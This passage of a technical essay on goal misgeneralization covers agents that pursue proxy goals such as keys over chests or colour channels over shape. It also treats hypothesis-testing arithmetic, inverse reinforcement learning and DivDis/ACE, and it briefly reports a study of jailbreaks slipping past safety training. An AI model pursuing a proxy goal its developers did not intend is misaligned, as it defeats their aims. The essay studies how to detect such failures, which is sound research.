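To interpret the result, Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. If the trained agent behaves more like the key-collector, that is good evidence that it learned the proxy. He also proposed testing the agent in a larger maze than any it had trained on, where collecting many keys would show that it could still navigate.

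The ideal chest-opener is easy to compute for small levels. For the oracle they use to find the best possible score, Abdel Sadek and colleagues list every order in which the agent could collect three keys and open three chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests there are 720 ways to choose and order the keys, 6 ways to order the chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. This gives

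$$720 \times 6 \times 5 = 21{,}600$$

sequences, and a computer can score them all.

But two hard-coded agents are too few to separate the four explanations. An agent that collects all the keys and then opens all the chests would look just like the pure key-collector until the keys ran out. The experimenter would need to add an agent that follows this routine, and several that maximize the mixed goal with different values of $\eta$. The experimenter would learn the most when these agents act differently. Suppose an agent is carrying a key and passes a chest one step off its path, with more keys ahead. An agent that values chests highly, even if it also values keys, should step aside and open the chest, while one that follows the fixed routine should walk past. Once the last key is collected, the routine-follower should head for the chests and the pure key-collector should have nothing left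 to do.

Bad planning is the hardest explanation to rule out this way, because there are many ways to plan badly. An experimenter could write a chest-seeker that miscounts its keys, but a close match with the agent's behavior would show only that this one kind of bad planning could explain it.

### Measuring a preference by its cost

Another approach is to make the agent give something up. In the discussion below the *team shard status report*, the team proposed placing several proxies in a new level so that moving toward one takes the agent away from another. The experimenter then moves one of them closer or further away and watches when the agent's choice changes. If the agent makes a detour for an object, it must value that object to some extent.

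For the key game, suppose the agent already has the key it needs for the last chest, and opening that chest ends the episode. A spare key would add $d$ steps to the journey. Ignoring the small discount on the key itself, an agent pursuing the mixed goal should take the detour if

$$1-\eta > \eta\,(1-\gamma^{d}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a 10-step detour, the right-hand side is about $0.01\eta$. The detour is therefore worth making even if the agent values a chest nearly 100 times as much as a key. For a 100-step detour, the limit falls to about 10 times.

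So in the original result, an agent that collects every key before opening the last chest may care very little about keys, because the delay reduces its reward so little. We would learn more if it refused the detour. To learn more from a detour the agent does take, the experimenter has to make it give up more for the keys, for instance by allowing only enough time to reach one of the two objects. The calculation also assumes that the agent plans well and discounts future reward at the rate used in training, and neither is certain for a trained network.

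The rule that an agent never makes a detour for something it doesn't value is also too strict, since a clumsy agent will sometimes wander towards keys by accident. A fair test therefore needs a control level without the key. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, which read a text version of a grid and moved through it one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Some wrong moves would go that way by chance, so the 75% is weaker evidence that the key attracted the model than it first appears.

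In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Because picking it up required no detour, this test can detect a very weak preference that a detour might hide. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in a matching grid without the key. Arghal and colleagues had not trained the model to collect keys in these grids, and they suspect that it associates keys with progress in games. The cause may therefore differ from the one in Langosco's agent, even though the behaviour is similar.

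They also investigated whether wrong moves came from an incorrect internal map of the maze, which bears on the bad-planning explanation. In ordinary grids without keys, they trained a small classifier to reconstruct the model's map from its internal activity, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The reconstructed maps were rough, with about 70% of squares correct, but the result suggests that many apparent failures to pursue the goal were errors about where things were. A similar analysis of a key-hoarding agent could show whether it internally represented having enough keys.

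## Did the maze agent learn colour, shape or something narrower?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line at a random place in a maze, then gave it a conflict test between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent took the gem 89% of the time (n=102). The natural reading is that it had learned to go for yellow things and that shape had little effect on its choice.

In the 2021 version of the work, Koch and colleagues trained the agent on a yellow gem and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. The agent went to the star, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, so it followed colour with both sets of objects. This seems unsurprising, because an image gives the colour of each pixel directly, while a network has to work out a shape from several pixels.

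A reader of the post by jbkjr and Langosco asked whether the agent could be made to follow shape instead of colour, perhaps by adding other objects to the training levels. For many agents, changing the colour of the test line was enough to make them do so. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect something narrower than yellow.

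### Lines that disappeared

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with the original experiment and noticed that its images often lacked the line or the gem. The game draws the maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. The largest mazes are 25 squares across, so each square is two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The objects that survived were one to four coloured pixels.

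An agent that can't see the red line can't choose it, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the original result relatively weak. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the two objects disappear independently, and that an agent goes to whichever one it can see. It would then see only the gem in 40% of levels, only the line in 10%, both in 40% and neither in 10%. An agent with no preference, choosing at random when it saw both or neither, would take the gem in

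$$0.40 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.65$$

of levels. An agent that always chose the gem when it saw both would take it in 85%. The observed 89% is much closer to the second figure, so the preference was probably real. But nearly half of the gem choices may have come from levels where the gem was the only object in view.

Shrinking also affected training, where the yellow line was often invisible. The agent may therefore have learned to search, for example by following the left-hand wall, as well as to approach the line. An object made of one to four pixels has hardly any shape to learn, which alone would make an agent more likely to learn colour.

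### A smaller maze

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and always used a 5-by-5 maze, where the agent could see their shapes. They also removed dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of about 40 hours, which made it practical to train hundreds of agents. The first one, trained on a yellow line, preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original.

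Each agent was tested on 1,000 levels it had not seen in training, recording which object it reached first and how many steps it took. A trained agent takes about 4 steps on average to reach an object and an agent moving at random takes 96, so the number of steps shows whether the agent can still navigate to objects.

As with the relocated coin, an agent will sometimes reach one object by accident on its way to the other. When the researchers made one object invisible, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. An agent that always heads for the gem should therefore reach it first in about 80% of levels, while an agent that always heads for the line should reach the gem first in about 20%. Reaching the gem first in well over 80% of levels would suggest that the agent is steering around the line.

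They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Each agent faced the yellow gem and a line that was red in one test, green in another and blue in a third:

- With the red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but still navigated well.
- With the green line, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most kept their skill.
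- With the blue line, some agents lost their skill.

The gem was the only yellow object in either test, so if the agents were pursuing yellow, they should have chosen the green line no more often than the red one. If they were pursuing lines, most should have taken the red line too.

### Yellow is two signals

The agent receives the picture as three colour channels, which are grids of numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue light. Yellow is full red and full green with no blue. A yellow line on a black background, where every number is 0, therefore appears as an identical bright line in the red and green channels and is invisible in the blue channel.

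A person sees one colour, but the agent receives two signals that are perfectly correlated in training. An agent that used only the red channel would earn the same reward as one that used only the green. The two agents would behave differently in the tests, however, because a red line is missing from the green channel and a green line is missing from the red:

| Test on a black background | Agent using only the red channel | Agent using only the green channel |
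|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Sees both; the line looks as it did in training | Sees only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both; the line looks as it did in training |
| Red line or green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

The agent that uses only green takes a yellow gem over a red line, so a tester would conclude that it goes by colour. But it probably takes a green line over a yellow gem, since the line is exactly what it saw in training. It then seems to go by shape, although it has followed the same rule in both tests.

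Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed this explanation for the split over the green line, but it did not explain why the red line had not split the agents in the same way. They suspected that the patterned backgrounds were the reason, because they contain more of some colours than others and so make objects easier to see in some channels. Against these backgrounds, an agent can also find a yellow line in a third way, as a dark mark in the blue channel. That may be why a blue line, which is bright in the blue channel, confused some agents.

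They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The red line and the green line now gave much more similar results when each was tested against the yellow gem, which supports their suspicion. When the agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they had learned to use both channels.

Retraining the agents with a different background changed how often they seemed to prefer a colour to a shape, even though the background was not meant to be related to the goal. The original test was supposed to separate two cues, colour and shape, but "yellow" contained at least two cues, and the red line included one of these but not the other.

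### What the channels leave unexplained

If the channel explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red one is probably relying on the green channel, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to these two preferences across the 100 agents and found a weaker relationship than they had expected. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.75).

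Measurement noise can't explain much of the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 levels per test, the standard error on each agent's percentage is at most 1.6 points. The true relationship may not be a straight line, and agents may differ in how sensitive they are to shape. The channel explanation requires some sensitivity to shape. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright to an agent that uses only green, so something about the line's form must make the agent choose it.

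Agent-8894 fits especially badly with the simple explanation that the agents used only the green channel. It preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. If it used only the green channel, it could not have seen the red line and would have gone to the gem instead. The researchers suggest that it had learned to recognize lines and also had a weaker preference for green.

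The most puzzling result came from 100 agents trained on a red line against a black background. A red line is visible in only one channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for the line and half for the gem. The researchers say they can't explain this.

In another test, these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line. They reached the red one first more than 80% of the time, as if avoiding the green one. The researchers think the agents may have mistaken the green line for a wall. A yellow line is also bright in the green channel, so the same mistake could have led some agents to avoid it and go to the red gem. If so, their choices depended on the green channel, where their target had never appeared.

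### The same training, a different preference

In these experiments the agents differed only in their seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the levels it trained on. All the agents were trained until they reached the line reliably, but some then preferred green lines to red ones and others preferred red. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training procedure allows several equally good solutions and chance decides which one the network learns.

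Retraining an agent a few times and repeating the same test may not reveal the problem. Langosco and colleagues saw the preference for the yellow gem in several training runs, and most of the first 100 agents in the smaller maze shared it. Tests with the green line showed how differently those agents had learned to find their target.

Rarer differences show up only in large groups. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 different choices between two objects. Two of the agents didn't prefer the white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating well. An agent that used only the blue channel would do this, because it couldn't see a yellow line on black, but the researchers did not establish the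 cause.

The researchers searched thousands of measurements for outliers, so it is unsurprising that they found some. But Agent-439's preference was measured on 1,000 levels and is not a measurement fluke. How often such agents arise is much less certain. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. Even if the rate is 1 in 512, a team that trained ten agents would have only a 2% chance of getting one like Agent-439.

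### When shape beats colour

In Brown and Young's 2026 maze experiments, by contrast, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. The images were larger, at 128 by 128 pixels, and each object filled a 16 by 16 square, so much more detail of its shape was visible. The red, green and blue objects each used a single colour channel. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the weakest cue, and agents trained on black objects relied on shape.

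Even within this study, the answer depended on the particular colour and shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. Brown and Young also fitted a model that estimates how strongly each feature drives generalization. The strengths were 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red falls between the cross and the diamond, which matches both agents' preferences. So it makes little sense to ask whether such networks prefer colour or shape in general.

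Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence. They argue that many similar sequences serve much the same purpose as repeating each one with different seeds. That is reasonable for their averages, but the contrast between the cross and the diamond comes from two individual agents, and retraining either might change it. The fitted strengths reduce this worry because they draw on all 298 agents in the study.

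Image classifiers have shown a similar preference for shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measured it in 15 networks that differed only in their seeds. All of them developed a strong preference, but its strength fluctuated widely within each network during training. The result can therefore also depend on when training stops.

### Beyond the maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that their maze may have been too simple and uniform for the agents to learn any meaningful generalization. They expect more complex agents that work from images to show real preferences between colour and shape, even if these agents did not. Photographs rarely contain colours confined to one or two channels, so the finding about red and green may apply only to toy problems.

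The effect of retraining is easier to find elsewhere. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could get a perfect score either by counting the brackets or by checking their order. They then tested the networks on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, such as one that begins with a closing bracket.

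All 270 networks scored at least 99% on strings like those in training. On the new strings, some networks counted the brackets and others checked their order. Which rule a network followed depended on its number of layers, a setting that penalizes large weights, and the random seed. A small group did neither and classified each string by its first bracket alone. That rule would have failed on half the strings the networks had correctly learned to reject. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A test can reveal behaviour that no rule consistent with the training data would predict.

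Language models vary between training runs too. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training and compared which manipulative prompts got past it. The results correlated at 0.98 between models built from the same initial training run, but at only 0.81 between models whose initial runs used the same data with different seeds.

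Scale may reduce this variation. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models with different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. But they measured how closely the models' next-word predictions agreed on average, and two models could agree closely on average and still differ in an unusual situation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that nobody could afford to repeat their experiment on the largest models, because it would mean training hundreds of copies. A finding about one of those models may therefore hold only for that copy.

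Large models also pick up cues that their developers didn't know were there. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined commercial models including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and traced odd behaviour in models with open training data to accidental patterns in that data. In one example, a model rejected true facts when the question came in a particular format. They describe such patterns as "often invisible to developers yet salient to models", a description that also fits the green channel.

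## How many proxy hypotheses can one test eliminate?

The number of hypotheses one test can eliminate depends mostly on what the tester assumes about the agent. If the agent follows exactly one of eight cues, a well-designed test eliminates four of the eight hypotheses about its goal. If it may combine ten cues in any way, a single test eliminates more than $10^{307}$ hypotheses, and an equal number remain.

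### One cue out of several

Suppose that $k$ cues always occurred together in training and that the agent follows exactly one of them. This gives $k$ hypotheses, one for each cue. A test moves $m$ of the cues to a new place and leaves the other $k-m$ at the old one. If the agent goes to the new place, it must be following one of the moved cues, so the test eliminates the other $k-m$ hypotheses. If it goes to the old place, the test eliminates the $m$ hypotheses for the moved cues.

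If each cue is equally likely to be the one the agent follows, the chance that it is among the moved ones is $m/k$. The expected number of eliminated hypotheses is therefore

$$\frac{m}{k}(k-m)+\frac{k-m}{k}\,m=\frac{2m(k-m)}{k}.$$

For eight cues this gives:

| Cues moved | Eliminated if the agent follows them | Eliminated if it does not | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1.75 |
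| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Moving one cue at a time makes each result easy to interpret, but it is slow. With eight cues, the first test has a one-in-eight chance of settling the question and otherwise eliminates only one hypothesis. This approach takes 4.4 tests on average and up to seven. A tester who splits the remaining cues in half each time always needs three, going from eight hypotheses to four, then two, then one. Halving $k$ cues this way takes about $\log_2 k$ tests, so ten are enough for 1,000 cues.

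*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) studies the general form of this strategy. The tester keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit the training behaviour and every test result so far, which learning theorists call the version space. The tester always runs the test that splits this list most evenly. No strategy can guarantee finding the right one of $k$ hypotheses in fewer than $\log_2 k$ tests, because $n$ tests with two possible results each can produce only $2^n$ different sequences of results.

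The tester can also fix all the tests in advance. Condon, Coskey and colleagues (2014), in *On generalizations of separating and splitting families*, give a short proof, usually credited to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, that this takes no more tests than $\log_2 k$ rounded up. Their example for eight items works as a test plan for eight cues:

- Test 1 moves cues 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Test 2 moves cues 1, 2, 5 and 6.
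- Test 3 moves cues 1, 3, 5 and 7.

Each cue moves in a different set of tests. Cue 3, for example, is the only one that moves in tests 1 and 3 but not in test 2, so an agent that goes to the new place in tests 1 and 3 and to the old place in test 2 must be following cue 3. To build such a plan for any number of cues, the tester numbers them from 0, writes each number in binary, and uses each digit to decide whether the cue moves in the corresponding test.

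The patterns also provide a quick check on any series of tests. If two cues have the same pattern, they are confounded, meaning that no result in the series can tell them apart. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) states the corresponding condition that any two hypotheses must give different results on at least one available test.

Moving half the cues at once may be impractical. Researchers studying cause and effect face the same problem, since they can often intervene on only a few variables at a time. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) gives a plan for that case. With 64 cues and at most eight moved per test, the plan needs 16 tests. Six tests would be enough without the limit, and moving the cues one at a time could take 63.

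### Six cues in CoinRun

In an ordinary CoinRun level, at least six cues mark the agent's destination. Three are properties of the coin: its colour, its shape, and that touching it ends the episode without killing the agent. The other three are related to the end of the level: its direction (right), the wall, and the place beside the wall where the coin normally is. These six are enough for the arithmetic.

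Relocating the coin splits the six cues evenly, moving three and leaving three where they were, so the test eliminates three hypotheses whatever the agent does. When the agent in Langosco et al. ran past the coin, the direction, wall and place hypotheses survived.

Their second test, the permeable end wall, separated direction from wall and place. The agent walked through every time, which left only direction. So two tests eliminated five of the six hypotheses, but this took some luck. If the agent had stopped at the wall, both wall and place would have survived, and the researchers would have needed a third test. Two tests can produce only four sequences of results, so no pair of tests is guaranteed to pick out one cue from six.

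Running the first test in more levels would not have replaced the second test. Suppose the tester puts the coin in a thousand random positions. In every level, the colour, the shape and the ending of the episode move together, while the direction, the wall and the usual place stay together. The patterns are now a thousand entries long, but there are still only two, so the extra levels don't separate any cues that the first level left together. They only measure more precisely how often the agent goes for the coin.

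Moving the coin can expose several proxies at once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a distinguishing level relative to one proxy, and the same level can meet their criterion for direction, wall and place. An agent following any of these proxies would then do badly in that level, which is enough to show that something is wrong. But if the agent would do badly in the same way under all three, the tester can't tell which one it has learned.

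If the agent had gone for the coin instead, the next step would have been harder. A tester can separate colour from shape by offering a coin-coloured box and a coin-shaped object in another colour, but can't separate out the ending of the episode this way, because the agent can't see it until it happens. The network has no memory and isn't learning during the test, so it can only associate an ending with the way something looks. If the tester secretly changed which object ended the episode, the agent would still go to the same object. Some hypotheses that sound different therefore make the same predictions about such an agent in every test of this kind.

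An even split may therefore not be available. According to Nowak, a nearly even one usually is if the tester can get from any test to any other in small steps that each change the predictions of only a few hypotheses. Suppose that in one level nearly all the surviving hypotheses predict that the agent goes left, and in another nearly all predict right. If the tester turns the first level into the second by changing one hypothesis's prediction at a time, some level along the way must split the hypotheses about evenly.

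In the most favourable case his theorem covers, each test leaves at most two thirds of the hypotheses, so 1,000 hypotheses need at most 18 tests instead of 10. His strategy picks the best test available at each step without looking ahead. Computing the best overall plan is much harder, and no efficient general method is known.

### Any combination of cues

So far each hypothesis has involved a single cue. But an agent could also combine cues, going to gold things only when they are round, or to anything with at least two of three familiar features. To count these possibilities, suppose the agent judges each possible destination by $k$ yes-or-no cues. A rule specifies, for every combination of answers, whether the agent goes there.

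There are $2^k$ combinations. Training settles only two of them: the agent goes where all the cues are present and doesn't go where none are. Each of the remaining combinations could go either way, so the number of rules that fit the training behaviour is

$$2^{\,2^k-2}.$$

For three cues, this number is $2^6$, or 64, and only three of those rules follow a single cue. For the six CoinRun cues it is $2^{62}$, about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, and for ten cues it is $2^{1022}$.

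A noise-free test of one new combination always halves the number of remaining rules. With three cues, the number falls from 64 to 32, then 16, and it takes all six tests to reach one. With ten cues, there are 1,022 untested combinations, and testing 1,000 of them still leaves $2^{22}$ rules, or about 4.2 million.

In CoinRun, moving the coin can test two combinations of cues at once. If the agent runs past the coin and finishes at the wall, we learn that it doesn't go to a place with only the coin-side cues but does go to one with only the end-side cues. These two results reduce the number of possible rules from $2^{62}$ to $2^{60}$. Testing a thousand more coin positions would repeat the same two combinations, so the number would stay at $2^{60}$.

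Both ways of counting describe the same test, but they differ in how much one result implies about other situations. If the agent follows a single cue and ignores a gold coin in one level, it must ignore gold in every level, whatever else is there. If any rule is possible, its behaviour with one combination of cues implies nothing about its behaviour with another. Exactly half of the surviving rules send the agent to an untested combination, however many others the tester has tried.

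The number of eliminated hypotheses is therefore a poor measure of what a test achieves. With ten cues, the first test eliminates $2^{1021}$ rules but doesn't help predict what the agent will do in the next untested situation. A better measure is how much the surviving hypotheses disagree about the situations that matter.

Some useful assumptions fall between the two extremes. Suppose the agent requires a particular set of cues and goes only where all of them are present. With ten cues there are 1,023 possible nonempty sets, far more than the number of rules under the single-cue assumption, but ten tests are enough to identify the right one. Each test removes one cue and leaves the other nine. If the agent no longer goes, it required the missing cue. So few tests are enough because the assumption about how cues combine already excludes most of the rules the agent could otherwise follow.

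Experiments have to settle which assumption is closest to the truth for trained networks. The single-cue assumption looks too simple for the maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, one of which seemed to recognize lines and also to have a weaker preference for green. The assumption that any rule is possible is too pessimistic, because trained networks can play levels they have never seen, which they couldn't do if they learned nothing about new situations from old ones. Brown and Young's model, which gives each colour and shape a strength, is a reasonable compromise as long as those strengths add together.

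### Goals that come in degrees

A tester may also want to know how much the agent values each thing, as with the agent that valued both keys and chests. There are then infinitely many hypotheses, so the tester can't usefully count them but can still ask how fast a series of tests narrows them down.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question for an agent that behaves optimally. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also value a second square $y$, which lies on some of those paths. A new arrangement of walls shows that it also values $y$. In a further maze, the agent prefers $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four steps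 away, which gives some idea of how much it values each.

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour leaves a reward uncertain. The first is experimental. The agent hasn't yet faced a situation in which the candidate rewards call for different behaviour, and more tests can fix that. Langosco and colleagues relate goal misgeneralization to this kind of uncertainty, since the agent may meet the situations that separate the candidate goals only after training. The second reason is representational. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what an optimal agent does, so no test can detect it. Nor can any test rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent might do anything.

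If the experimenter can build any environment at all, the experimental uncertainty shrinks quickly. Suppose there are 100 states, and the experimenter wants to know the value of each to within 1% of the range between the worst and the best. The method has three stages:

1. Pair the states off and let the agent choose within each pair, either staying where it is or moving to the other state. The preferred states go through to the next round. After seven rounds the best state remains.
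2. Find the worst state in the same way, in another seven rounds.
3. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If it gambles, make the odds worse; if it stays, make them better. Seven rounds of halving give the required precision.

The total is about 21 experiments, far fewer than the number of states, because each experiment reveals the agent's choice in every state. A single run through a CoinRun level reveals much less about the agent's choices.

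Real experimenters can't build every environment, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many approaches they tried misjudged some square's value by more than 5 on average. For a series of mazes, they propose choosing each new one to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible, even if the agent responds in the least helpful way. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy.

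The results depend on the assumption that the agent behaves optimally in every new environment. A trained network can't replan from scratch when the experimenter rearranges the walls, and if the network makes a mistake, the method will count it as evidence of a preference.

Some randomness can help, provided the experimenter knows its form. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose training rewards them for choosing somewhat randomly. Such an agent takes a slightly better option slightly more often, so its choice frequencies show the size of a preference as well as its direction. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines its reward up to an added constant.

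### When the results are noisy

A single run rarely eliminates a hypothesis, because an agent that pursues the coin sometimes dies before reaching it, and one that ignores coins often runs into them. Each result instead changes the relative odds of any two hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much.

Suppose that a coin-seeker gets a relocated coin in 95% of levels. This figure is an assumption. For an agent that ignores coins, take 55.5%, the rate of the blind policy that Armstrong and colleagues ran. If the agent gets the coin, the ratio is

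$$\frac{0.95}{0.555}\approx 1.7$$

in favour of seeking. If it misses, the ratio is

$$\frac{1-0.555}{1-0.95}=\frac{0.445}{0.05}=8.9$$

in favour of ignoring. One missed coin therefore outweighs four collected ones, because a competent coin-seeker should almost never miss, while both kinds of agent usually collect.

If the levels are independent, the ratios multiply:

| Result in ten levels | Likelihood ratio |
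|---|---|
| 10 coins | 216 to 1 for seeking |
| 9 coins | 14 to 1 for seeking |
| 8 coins | About even |
| 6 coins | 250 to 1 for ignoring |

A score of eight coins out of ten barely favours either hypothesis, even though it sounds good. After any of these results, the tester's confidence should also depend on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

One simple way to handle noise is to repeat each test and go by the majority of the results. Nowak proves that this works if each result is right more than half the time. The relocated-coin test doesn't meet that condition, because an agent that ignores coins still gets the coin in most levels. A majority vote would classify that agent as a coin-seeker, and testing more levels would make that error more likely. In this example, the cutoff for calling an agent a coin-seeker should be about 80% of levels rather than 50%.

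Nowak's preferred method is closer to the likelihood ratios. The tester gives each hypothesis a weight, and after each result reduces the weight of those that predicted it wrongly but doesn't eliminate them. If the reduction is fourfold, for example, a hypothesis that fails once can recover by succeeding later where its rivals fail. The tester then chooses the next test to be the one on which the weighted predictions are most evenly divided.

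The number of levels needed depends heavily on the assumed 95% success rate. If an agent ignores coins, about seven levels are enough on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 against a seeker that succeeds 95% of the time. But the agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained to seek coins got only 71.7% of them. Against a seeker with that success rate, a missed coin favours ignoring by only 1.6 to 1, and the tester would need about 78 levels. Before running the test, it is worth measuring how often an agent known to want the coin gets it.

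Choosing better levels can save most of this effort. Suppose the coin is on a side platform that a coin-seeking agent would reach 95% of the time and an agent just passing through would reach 5% of the time. If the agent collects the coin once, that favours the coin-seeking hypothesis by 19 to 1.

A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses on the list. The ordinary trained agent's score of 59.13% favours the 55.5% hypothesis over the 95% one by an enormous factor, but neither hypothesis fits, because the agent did reliably better than the blind policy, probably by surviving longer.

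Nowak considers the case where the right hypothesis may be missing from the list. The tester divides the $n$ available tests into three equal parts. The first part follows the strategy of even splits, the second uses situations chosen at random, and each produces a favourite hypothesis. The third part decides between the two favourites by testing situations on which they disagree. The expected error rate of the final choice is at most $\sqrt{3/n}$ above that of the better favourite. This protects against a badly chosen series of tests, but the final choice still comes from the original list.

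### Letting a network propose the rivals

The methods so far require someone to write down the hypotheses first. With images or text, a developer may not know which cues are correlated in the training data, so it would help to have a program that finds rival hypotheses and the cases that distinguish them.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method for training image and text classifiers. It uses a labelled training set in which two cues indicate the same label, and a second, unlabelled set in which they sometimes indicate different labels. In the paper's running example, every training picture of a cow has grass in the background and every picture of a camel has sand. A classifier that went by the animal and one that went by the background would both label every training picture correctly.

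DivDis trains a network with several output layers, called heads, that share the same lower layers. It mainly trains the heads to each label the training pictures correctly, while making their answers on the unlabelled pictures as close as possible to statistically independent. If it works, one head learns to recognize the animal and another the background.

Training pushes the heads toward independent predictions on the new pictures, so knowing one head's label should not help to predict the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could use the same feature as the other head and always output the opposite label. An additional penalty discourages a head from giving every new picture the same label.

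In the second stage, DivDis chooses between the heads. It ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top-ranked ones. A cow in the desert is useful to label, but a cow on grass is not, because the heads' predictions for it already match. DivDis then keeps the head whose predictions best match the person's labels. This is the same principle as choosing the test that splits the surviving hypotheses most evenly.

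Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the model was meant to classify by the photograph. On pictures where the digit no longer predicted the photograph, three existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis scored over 75%. One label was enough to choose the better of its two heads, as expected when choosing between two hypotheses.

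Another test of DivDis used photographs of land birds and water birds, with every training bird on its usual background. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two separately trained networks reached only 36.0% by the same measure, even with the same procedure for choosing between them. Training more than once is therefore a poor substitute for deliberately looking for rival hypotheses, because separate networks may all learn the same easy cue.

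Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that this success depends heavily on how often the two cues agree in the unlabelled pictures. DivDis did best when they agreed half the time, which is when an animal classifier and a background classifier give independent answers. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement, did best when the cues never agreed. A method's accuracy could fall by as much as 30 percentage points away from its best setting. When the cues always agreed, both methods did no better than guessing, because the unlabelled pictures contained no decorrelating test.

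Using the second-best choice of network and initial training instead of the best could also lower performance by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues point out that if the right hypothesis isn't among the heads, the second stage can't recover it. Adding heads doesn't always solve this. On a toy problem with points in a plane, Lee and colleagues found that 20 heads covered the whole range of straight dividing lines that fit the training data, but on realistic images, Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from more than two. So these methods can propose a plausible rival, but they list only a tiny fraction of the rules that fit the training data.

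Armstrong and colleagues applied the approach to CoinRun with ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). They knew of no earlier work that had used the approach in reinforcement learning. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, where it saw which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with relocated coins, without receiving any reward information. It moved mostly right and recorded the first 50 time steps of each level.

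From these recordings, ACE produced two hypotheses: that the reward came from reaching the right-hand end of the level, or that it came from getting the coin. ACE could then show a person two images, each scoring highly under one hypothesis, and ask which was correct. The answer is a single bit of information. With the coin hypothesis selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with relocated coins, using its own estimate of the reward.

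The researchers compared four agents on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
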